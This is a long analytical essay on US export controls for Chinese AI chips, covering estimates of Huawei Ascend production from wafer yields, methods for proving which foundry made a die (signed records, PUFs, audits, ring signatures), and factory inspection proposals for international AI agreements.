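The prohibition used to come up mostly when companies reported their own violations. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, traces the newer use to 2022, when BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in violation of US rules. After that, anyone who serviced a listed plane had knowledge of the apparent violation. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, compares this to sending an is-informed letter to a whole industry.

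The comparison with the aircraft is weaker than it looks, because BIS identified individual planes and a specific flight for each, but inferred the AI chip violations from the type of chip and the nationality of its designer. That inference is very strong for Huawei, which is very unlikely to have obtained a license, and TechInsights' examination of the silicon supports it. It is weaker for a small designer that is not on the Entity List and may have ordered its chips abroad before the rules covered them.

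According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials went further in conversations with industry groups. They said that a company would face enforcement if it supplied any item that a third party would build into a server containing such a chip, or if it provided updates to software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, because a company that sells a power supply for an Ascend server is arguably not using or servicing the Ascend. The rule's text seems to fit the software case more closely, since an update that makes a chip work better is a kind of servicing. Lichtenbaum suggested that BIS put its interpretation and reasoning in an official document.

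BIS's first press release said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but BIS soon replaced that statement with a warning about risks. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped carry out the US measure could be breaking Chinese law. A multinational with a data center in Shanghai can therefore face a legal threat from the US if it buys Ascend chips, and from China if it avoids them to comply with the US measure.

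The guidance appears to still be in effect at the end of 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted guidance on general prohibition 10*, an entry in a policy tracker, showed no later change as of May 2026, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) still included the Ascend warning among BIS's actions in a mid-year review. The first step of BIS's argument relies mainly on the foreign direct product rule, and the November 19, 2026 rule left its worldwide scope for AI chips in place, as Morrison Foerster notes. But the guidance is only BIS's reading of its regulations. BIS could withdraw it without a new rule, and a court could disagree with it.

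#### What a buyer can do when the foundry is unnamed

A buyer can start with the datasheet. If a data-center chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 1,600, it is outside 3A090 and the presumption doesn't apply to it.

For a chip above the limits, the designer's headquarters usually matters more than the foundry. Zhonghao Xinying's Chana, for example, is over the limits if the company's performance claim refers to peak speed. A foreign foundry would now need a license to ship it to China, and BIS says that SMIC would need one even for a transfer within China. Knowing the foundry would therefore not show that the chip complied with export rules, though knowing the date of manufacture might, because the earliest Chana chips may predate the stricter limits of November 2023.

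When a chip's designer is outside China, its status depends on which foundry made it. BIS's definition covers chips "developed or produced" by Chinese companies, so a Singaporean designer's accelerator would fall under the presumption if SMIC made it but not if TSMC did. A buyer of such a chip should insist on knowing the foundry's name, at least in confidence.

In either case, BIS tells buyers to confirm with the supplier, before doing anything with the chip, that one license covered the transfer of the production technology to the foundry and another covered the chip on its way back. A supplier can show these documents under a confidentiality agreement without publicly naming its foundry. If it refuses, the buyer can decline the chip or ask BIS for authorization. A warranty in the contract would help the buyer recover its losses, but would not remove the knowledge that BIS says the buyer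 has. The testing exemption does not solve the problem either, since opening a chip could identify the foundry but could not provide a license.

The guidance also affects companies that never buy an Ascend chip. Crowell & Moring reads the presumption as binding people both inside and outside the United States. Lichtenbaum advises suppliers to find out whether their customers run such chips and to get written confirmation of compliance from those that do. A company that rents time on Ascend servers arguably "uses" the chips too.

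### From wafers to chips

Nobody outside Huawei and its suppliers has a count of Ascends. Analysts estimate the number of working dies a foundry can make by multiplying four quantities:

wafers processed × dies per wafer × yield × share of capacity given to the product

Dies per wafer is simple geometry. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm², but rectangular dies don't fit neatly at the round edge. A common approximation subtracts the dies lost there:

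dies per wafer = π × 150² ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A)

where A is the area of the die in mm². The table applies this to the logic dies of the 910C and the 950, with the simple yield model and an illustrative defect rate of 0.2 per cm². Both products use two dies per chip.

| | 910C die, 665 mm² | 950 die, 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer area ÷ die area | 106 | 177 |
| Lost at the edge | 26 | 33 |
| Whole dies | 80 | 143 |
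| Yield | 26% | 45% |
| Good dies | 21 | 64 |
| Finished chips, if packaging never fails | 10 | 32 |
| Total TPP of the good dies | About 134,000 | About 256,000 |

The smaller die has 60% of the area of the larger one, and a wafer produces three times as many good dies, because about 1.8 times as many fit on it and the yield is 1.7 times as high. Each 950 is weaker than a 910C, with a TPP of 8,000 against 12,800, but a wafer of 950 dies provides almost twice as much computing power, which is a good reason for Huawei to have made the change.

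SMIC makes the 910C's dies on N+2 and reportedly makes the 950's on N+3, which is newer and probably has more defects. The advantage in good dies would disappear only if N+3 had about 0.48 defects per cm², more than double the assumed rate. The model overstates losses from defects, because real defects tend to cluster and not every defect ruins a die, but the table also ignores packaging losses, which would reduce the number of usable chips.

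Suppose a foundry processes 50,000 advanced wafers a month and gives Huawei 10% of them, or 60,000 wafers a year. That would be enough for about 630,000 910Cs or 1.9 million 950s. If the number of wafers, the yield and Huawei's share could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true output could be from 0.3 to 3.4 times these estimates.

### The published estimates

Only some of the published figures are forecasts of finished chips. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) examines a Bloomberg report whose sources said Cambricon aimed to more than triple its output to about 500,000 chips, which implies fewer than 170,000 in 2025.

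| What is counted | Estimate by | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascends | Kessler, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | None given |
| Huawei Ascends | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | About 300,000 without more foreign HBM |
| Huawei Ascends | Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Cambricon accelerators | Bloomberg's sources, late 2025 | Under 170,000 | 500,000, as a target |
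| SMIC wafers per month, 7 nm and below | Patel and colleagues | 45,000 by year-end | 60,000 |

Epoch AI's 2025 figure almost matches that of Patel and colleagues. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems because Epoch AI takes some of its inputs on memory production from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work. For 2026, Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million.

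The fivefold gap for 2026 comes mostly from different assumptions about memory. Patel and colleagues thought that memory slower than HBM was unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei aimed the 950PR at prefill, the stage in which a model processes its prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. The 950PRs in Epoch AI's estimate account for more than half the gap.

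The remaining disagreements concern logic dies.

#### Stockpiled TSMC dies

Patel and colleagues say Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two. They estimate 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the others were 910Bs, the chips from those two years used about 2 million dies. Epoch AI's figure of 430,000 910Cs for 2026 would add another 860,000. The three-year total would be about 2.8 million dies, or somewhat more if some of the 2024 chips were 910Cs.

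TSMC's dies could therefore have covered nearly every 910-series chip in these estimates for three years. SMIC certainly made some of the dies, and Patel and colleagues think its 2025 output was enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had enough memory to finish. But nobody can work out how many AI dies SMIC made from the number of 910s Huawei sold. The TSMC dies might also help explain Kessler's low figure, if BIS was counting only what Chinese factories could make.

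#### Yield

TrendForce puts yields on SMIC's N+3 and N+4 processes at around 20% but gives no die size, so the defect rate can't be calculated from its figure. If the 20% refers to a 400 mm² die, the defect rate is 0.4 per cm². If it refers to a 140 mm² phone processor, the rate is 1.15 per cm², and only 1% of 400 mm² dies would work.

Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million 950s of all kinds, which need 2.14 million good dies. The wafers required are:

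- at a 45% yield, about 2,800 a month
- at a 20% yield, about 6,200 a month
- at a 1% yield, about 125,000 a month, twice what Patel and colleagues expect of SMIC's entire advanced capacity

The last case is impossible, so either TrendForce's 20% refers to large dies, or SMIC has improved since December 2025, or Huawei is making far fewer 950s than Epoch AI believes.

#### Who gets SMIC's wafers

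Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC would no longer hold Huawei back by the end of 2025. Three months later, TrendForce warned that competition for SMIC's N+2 wafers could sharply limit Cambricon. TrendForce thinks that SMIC has little room to expand because of restrictions on importing equipment and spare parts, and that its switch to Chinese tools is making production less stable.

TrendForce says Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads, MetaX, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Huawei all rely on N+2 for their best products. That may overstate demand for N+2, since the Financial Times later named Baidu's chip unit as a Samsung customer. Meeting the AI demand would also take few wafers. If each of Cambricon's 500,000 chips used one die as big as the 910C's, the company would need about 2,000 wafers a month at the illustrative yield, or 4% of a 50,000-wafer monthly capacity.

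Phone chips use many more wafers. A wafer holds about 450 dies the size of Huawei's Kirin 9030, of which about 340 would work at the same defect rate. Supplying 50 million phones a year would therefore take some 12,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues noted that SMIC gave Ascend only a small share of its capacity because smaller phone processors were better business, and that Xiaomi and Oppo eased the demand on SMIC by using TSMC. The US rule of November 2026 may end that relief, and Beijing may then have to tell SMIC which customers to serve first.

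At 21 good dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 5 million Ascend dies a year. Patel and colleagues wrote that this capacity would be enough for millions of dies a month, but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of 665 mm² even if every one works. They probably meant millions a year.

#### Huali and Huawei's own factories

An estimate based on SMIC's wafers also leaves out Huali, which may be running nearly the same processes under license from SMIC. Each 1,000 wafers a month at Huali would supply the logic for about 380,000 Ascend 950s a year at the illustrative yield. A modest line there could noticeably raise China's output without changing SMIC's figures.

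Huawei's factories are even harder to assess. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and cite reporting that these plants together could outproduce SMIC by 2026. But having the equipment doesn't mean Huawei can run it well, and in September 2025 SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips.

### Counting by each meaning

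Epoch AI breaks its 2026 estimate down by chip and memory source, so readers can work out how many Ascends are domestic under each definition. Besides the 750,000 950PRs and the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, the estimate includes 430,000 910Cs with foreign HBM and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

| Meaning | Huawei AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Designed in China | 1.5 million |
| Packaged in China | 1.5 million, presumably |
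| Logic etched in China | 1.07 to 1.5 million, depending on who made the 910C dies |
| Logic and memory both etched in China | 990,000 |
| The same, counting only chips with HBM | 240,000 |
| Free of foreign tools and licenses | Probably none |

These counts assume that Chinese factories made all the 950's logic dies, which no published teardown has confirmed, and that the 950PR's memory is Chinese.

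The chips also differ in computing power. Measured by TPP, a 910C has about 0.8 times the power of an Nvidia H100, and a 950 about 0.5 times. The 510,000 chips with foreign HBM make up 34% of the units but about 44% of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates the year's output at 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's. It expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026, so the different counts should move closer together from 2027, unless smuggled memory makes up the shortfall.

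## What would prove where and how a chip was made

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 leaves open who made the logic dies in 430,000 of Huawei's chips. Huawei could settle this with a record linking each die to a wafer and each wafer to a factory, if outsiders had reason to trust it. Chip factories already collect most of this information for their own use. The main difficulty is sharing it in a form that outsiders can check.

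### Provenance, identity, location and integrity

Proof of provenance is evidence of which factory made a die, on which process and when. It is easy to confuse with three other things a checker might want to establish:

- identity: this is the same chip that someone recorded or examined earlier
- location: where the chip is now
- integrity: the chip matches its specification, and nobody has altered the design

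A chip's integrity depends on the specification it is checked against. A weapons program would compare a chip with its own design file. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) uses "integrity" to mean that a chip has whatever hardware features an agreement requires.

Suppose a seller tells a data center in Singapore that its accelerators came from Samsung's plant in Texas. For each test, the table shows how one of those chips could fail it but pass the other three.

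| What really happened | Provenance | Identity | Location | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung made the wafers in South Korea | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A reseller swapped the chip for another from the same batch and copied its serial number | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The data center's owner sent the chip to Shenzhen | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Someone added a hidden circuit to a mask before production | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

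Location is the easiest of the four to check from a distance. A chip that holds a secret key can answer a message from a server whose position is known. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 km from the server. The timing is not evidence of who made the chip.

### Records that follow a die

A foundry could build a provenance record in five steps:

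1. A laser marks each blank wafer with a number.
2. The factory's software logs the machines, masks and dates for that wafer.
3. Testers probe the finished wafer and record the row and column of every die, and whether it works.
4. The foundry signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the foundry signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.
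5. The packager adds a list of which dies went into which package, and signs that too.

SemiWiki's *Semiconductor Hardware Security Assurance*, an industry wiki page, recommends this kind of tracking from wafer to die, along with controls on overbuilding, where a foundry makes more chips than the customer ordered.

A signature shows who signed a file but not whether the contents are true. A foundry that wanted to hide a batch could sign a false file or leave some wafers out. A useful record also has to cover the dies that fail. A lot of 25 wafers, with dies the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 910C, has 2,000 die positions. At the 26% yield used earlier, 520 of them work. If nobody accounts for the other 1,480, some could leave the factory as scrap and later be used as accelerators with a faulty core switched off.

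A chip designer has some protection against overbuilding by its foundry if the chip won't run without a key that the designer loads after manufacture. The US Air Force has funded research on locked designs, and NIST, the US standards agency, lists the Air Force's Locked Electronics for Assured Design program among several government efforts on chip security. Locking doesn't help an outsider who distrusts the designer.

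#### Tying the record to the silicon

The laser mark is on the wafer, so individual dies don't carry it once the wafer is cut. The tester therefore usually records the lot, wafer and position in each die by permanently blowing tiny fuses. But whoever controls the tester can enter false information or copy one die's record into another, so the fused record alone does not prove a die's origin.

A die's on-chip SRAM can also serve as its fingerprint. When power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, usually depending on accidental differences between its transistors. A circuit that exploits this is called a physically unclonable function, or PUF. If a checker compares 1,000 cells, two readings of the same die might differ in about 50 places because of noise, while readings of two different dies would differ in about 500. The standard deviation of the second figure is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5)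 ≈ 16, so a cutoff of 250 would almost never confuse the two cases. The chip can derive a secret key from the pattern and use it to answer a random challenge, which a copied serial number can't do.

SemiWiki's page recommends deriving such keys inside a trusted facility and binding them to both die and package. If the designer records the fingerprints after packaging, they prove a chip's identity only from that day on. To prove where and how a chip was made, the foundry has to record them while the dies are still on the wafer and sign them together with the wafer's history. Nobody can do this for dies that have already left the foundry, such as the TSMC dies in Huawei's stockpile.

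#### Checks by people outside the foundry

US law already relies on packagers to attest to transistor counts, and a packager could attest to origin in a similar way. It would receive whole wafers under seal, read the laser marks before sawing, and compare them with the foundry's file. This works only if the wafers come straight from the foundry. A packager that gets loose dies from a customer's warehouse years after production has only the customer's word for where they were made.

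Independent auditors can check a foundry's records against evidence that is harder to fake. They might compare the number of wafers in the files with the number of blank wafers the plant bought, check that the masks are in storage, and trace a few orders through to payment and delivery. They have to see every production line, including undisclosed ones, and an auditor paid by the foundry has an incentive to be less thorough.

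Governments often accept less than an audit. ZDNet Korea reported in 2026 on a proposed US procurement rule that would restrict Chinese chips in federal purchases, partly because risks become harder to identify once a chip is inside a finished product. That is a good reason to collect evidence at the wafer stage. But the 2022 law behind the rule lets contractors rely on their suppliers' certifications and does not require an outside audit, so the evidence may be a chain of signed statements like the one in a Chinese tender.

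Random teardown is the only one of these methods that doesn't require an honest party in the supply chain. An inspector buys chips at random, reads their identifiers, looks up the records, and opens the chips to see whether the transistors fit the process on file. A few dozen samples are enough to catch a second foundry that makes a tenth of the chips, if the samples are truly random. In the Singapore example, though, a teardown would probably not catch the seller, because Samsung could run the same process in both countries.

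### What the US military has tried

The Pentagon has worked on a version of this problem for two decades, with advantages most buyers lack. It pays for the chips, often owns the design file, and can put people inside the factory.

The original solution of the US Department of Defense (now the Department of War) was to certify the factory. According to IDA, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, the department created the Trusted Foundry program to secure a US-based supply of chips. A department instruction required any chip custom-made for military use to come from a supplier accredited by the department's own microelectronics agency. Suppliers were accredited for particular steps of production. The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017) lists GlobalFoundries' plant in Vermont for mask making and wafer production, a General Dynamics office in Arizona for design,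 and a small California company for packaging and testing. A chip could therefore be designed, made, packaged, and tested entirely by accredited companies.

The model depended on an accredited factory being able to make the chips that programs needed. A Department of Defense budget document for fiscal 2018 stated that about 30% of major weapons programs relied on the only accredited foundry with state-of-the-art technology. Participants in a workshop published as the National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016) heard that no alternative existed, and that officials were working to keep two GlobalFoundries plants available and to let programs make "lifetime buys" of parts. GlobalFoundries stopped developing a 7 nm process in 2018, which left the most advanced chips to foundries outside the program.

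In May 2020 a senior Pentagon official told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed, and that the department would instead assume nothing it bought was safe and validate everything. The department called the new method quantifiable assurance. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) describes a process in which a program estimates the threats to a chip numerically, plans countermeasures, justifies any remaining risk, and has someone evaluate the analysis. A commercial foundry could then make the chip without its staff needing security clearances.

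The transition went badly. The Pentagon missed Congress's January 1, 2021 deadline for new supply chain standards. In April 2021 the National Security Agency (NSA), which was supposed to analyze the threats, declined to co-lead the work because it couldn't expand its capacity in time. A year later a deputy under secretary told the inspector general that the department could not plan a transition until someone had proven that the new method worked.

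An expert committee's report for the U.S. Air Force quotes the Pentagon's condition for a new method as protection "equal to or greater than" what the Trusted Foundry model provides, and calls proving this a fundamental challenge. One likely reason is that accreditation gives only a yes or a no, not the probability that an accredited factory will let a tampered chip through, so there is no figure to compare with the new method's results.

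#### NSA's levels of assurance

NSA wrote part of the method in *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), which defines hardware assurance as an "evidence-supported level of confidence" that a chip has no unexpected characteristics or behavior due to an adversary or a known weakness. It sets three levels of assurance, based on the harm that would result if the system containing the chip failed or an enemy subverted it. At the first level, the military keeps its essential capabilities even if the system fails. At the third, the failure may threaten the existence of the US government.

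Each level determines which attacks a program has to guard against. NSA rates an attack by how much it requires of the attacker, from a single available point of access and public technology up to a national priority, and by its usefulness, including how precisely the attacker can aim it. NSA also warns against judging a component by its apparent importance, because even a simple part that distributes power could be catastrophic if an attacker controlled it.

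Most of NSA's detailed advice then dealt with reprogrammable chips. According to NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, which lists the agency's reports, the first two on fixed custom chips appeared on August 25, 2026. One catalogs threats in 18 categories, and the other covers the first level of assurance. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* says the assurance report is the first of three such reports and offers several countermeasures for each program to choose from.

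The chip company Rambus, which sells security technology and so has an interest in the subject, has described the first-level report in more detail. Six years after an official declared the trusted foundry model a failure, the report still requires programs to use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver. If any part of the work takes place outside accredited companies, programs should add their own validation through measured assurance. The threats the report covers run from the written design requirements through tape-out, wafer production, sawing and packaging to delivery.

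Little of this applies to commercial AI chips. Rambus notes that the report mainly covers packages with a single die, which leaves out accelerators such as Nvidia's Blackwell. More importantly, NSA is concerned with whether a chip has been tampered with. A chip from an unaccredited Taiwanese factory can satisfy NSA if enough testing shows no tampering, even if the foundry broke export controls. The countermeasures also assume that the customer controls the design, but someone who buys a finished Chana has no design file to compare it with.

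### Counting chips at the factory in proposed AI agreements

Some researchers want to go further and put inspectors in chip factories, known as fabs. They are planning for a possible treaty to limit dangerous AI development, under which each country would need to know how many AI chips the others had. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data center, but not in one they don't know about. If they know how many chips the fabs produced, they can subtract the declared ones to find how many are missing.

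The 2023 study of nuclear verification sets out such a system. States would ensure that their advanced AI chips had certain design features, including a unique identifier. They would report the location and specifications of every such chip, and of the machines that make them, to an international body, and would keep the chips in registered places except for limited periods in transit. Inspectors would then check that few AI chips were operating at undeclared sites and that few declared chips lacked the required features. Allowing a few exceptions is sensible because a handful of missing chips could not train a frontier model.

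*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspecting chip factories, possibly with inspectors always present, to determine how many chips they make and of what kind. It cites arms control as a precedent, where inspectors have counted the warheads on deployed missiles. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds cameras, employee interviews, inventory audits and documents that track components through the supply chain. Inspectors would check that a plant had the capacity it claimed and was not producing or distributing chips without permission.

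Dies are much harder to count than missiles, because a foundry also produces an unknown number of defective ones. In the earlier example, 60,000 wafers a year with room for 80 dies of the 910C's size on each would give 4.8 million die positions. If the foundry's real yield were 30% but it reported 26%, it could divert 192,000 working dies, enough for 96,000 accelerators, and its wafer counts would still be correct. Inspectors would therefore need to see the test results for each wafer and watch the plant destroy its scrap.

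Counting chips at the factory also misses those made before the inspectors arrived, and Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies shows how many that can be. Reporting chipmaking machines as well as chips would help expose a secret factory, as long as only a few companies can build the machines. Huawei's effort to copy foreign tools weakens that assumption each year.

The proposals acknowledge some of their limits. The 2024 paper classes factory inspections among the methods that depend on access, so they work only while the host country lets inspectors in. The 2025 paper also considers a shared list of countries to which members would not export AI chips, but says "it appears difficult" to keep this effective if a member later decides to break the agreement. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes a fallback in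 case verification fails. If its technical body could not be confident that chips were not doing prohibited work, such as large-scale training, their operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods would verify that they stayed off. The same body would lead research into better monitoring technology.

Switching a chip off would ensure that it isn't computing anything, even if its origin were unknown. But that is far more than any export control agency can now demand of a chip in another country.

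### Proving a permitted foundry without naming it

Suppose a designer in Singapore sells an accelerator powerful enough to fall under US chip controls. BIS would presume a violation if SMIC had made it, so buyers want to know that SMIC did not. Samsung actually made the chip, but the designer doesn't want competitors to find out where it has secured capacity. The designer wants to prove only that the maker is on a list of permitted foundries, say TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

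A trusted third party could do this without new technology. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement would visit the foundry, find the order, draw chips at random from the designer's stock and match their identifiers to the foundry's records. The auditor would sign a statement that the maker of these chips is on the list. Buyers would have to trust the auditor to be competent and honest, and the designer would have to trust it to keep the foundry's identity secret, even under a subpoena.

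Cryptography can remove the need to trust anyone with the name. Each foundry on the list publishes a public key Y = g^x, where g is a number everyone knows and x is the foundry's secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, which makes it impractical to work back from Y to x. Call the keys Y₁ for TSMC, Y₂ for Samsung and Y₃ for Intel. Samsung signs the die's fingerprint as follows:

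1. It picks random numbers c₁, s₁, c₃, s₃ and r.
2. It computes R₁ = g^s₁ ÷ Y₁^c₁, R₃ = g^s₃ ÷ Y₃^c₃ and R₂ = g^r.
3. It feeds the fingerprint, R₁, R₂ and R₃ into a hash function, which turns them into a number c that nobody can predict or steer.
4. It sets c₂ = c − c₁ − c₃ and s₂ = r + c₂x₂.
5. The buyer checks that c₁, c₂ and c₃ add up to c, and that g^s = R × Y^c holds for each of the three foundries.

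Samsung could choose c₁ and c₃ freely, which let it make up valid answers for TSMC and Intel without their secrets. But the hash then determined c₂, and only someone who knows x₂ can answer a value they didn't choose. The buyer sees that all three equations hold but can't tell which value the hash determined. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman named this kind of scheme a ring signature in 2001. TSMC and Intel only have to publish their keys.

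The buyer would still have to challenge the chip to confirm that it holds the fingerprint Samsung signed. Samsung's identity would also be poorly hidden, because a teardown would identify its process, and with only three names on the list a competitor might guess from the node and the launch date. The signature would let the designer keep the name out of a prospectus or a product page, which may be all the designer wants.

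A more serious weakness is that the proof doesn't show who the chip was made for. TSMC would be on any list of permitted foundries, and it made the dies that ended up in Huawei's accelerators, so Sophgo could have shown a valid signature for every one of them. To catch a case like that, the signed record would also have to cover the customer and the export license, but the foundry can only sign what it knows about its customer.

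#### If the foundry or its government refuses

Both methods need the foundry's cooperation. If Samsung declines to sign, the cryptographic method has no signature to conceal. If it declines to open its records, the auditor can inspect only the designer's own invoices, bank transfers and shipping papers. A foundry might refuse for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of changing its software for a small customer.

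The designer would still have one option, which no foundry would have to approve. It could have a laboratory buy and open random chips and certify only that the process belongs to a foundry on the list. The certificate would rule out SMIC with fair confidence, but it would not show which plant made the chips or when.

A government's refusal is harder to get around. If the foundry is in China, the Data Security Law of 2021 bars it from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A private auditor is neither, but it may still feel unsafe working in China. In March 2023 the Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five of its employees.

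Beijing has given in to US demands for access before. For years it kept US regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would eventually have ended their roughly 200 listings on American exchanges, and in 2022 Beijing let US inspectors examine the audit files in Hong Kong. SMIC is already under US sanctions, so Washington would have much less to threaten it with and would probably have to offer something instead.
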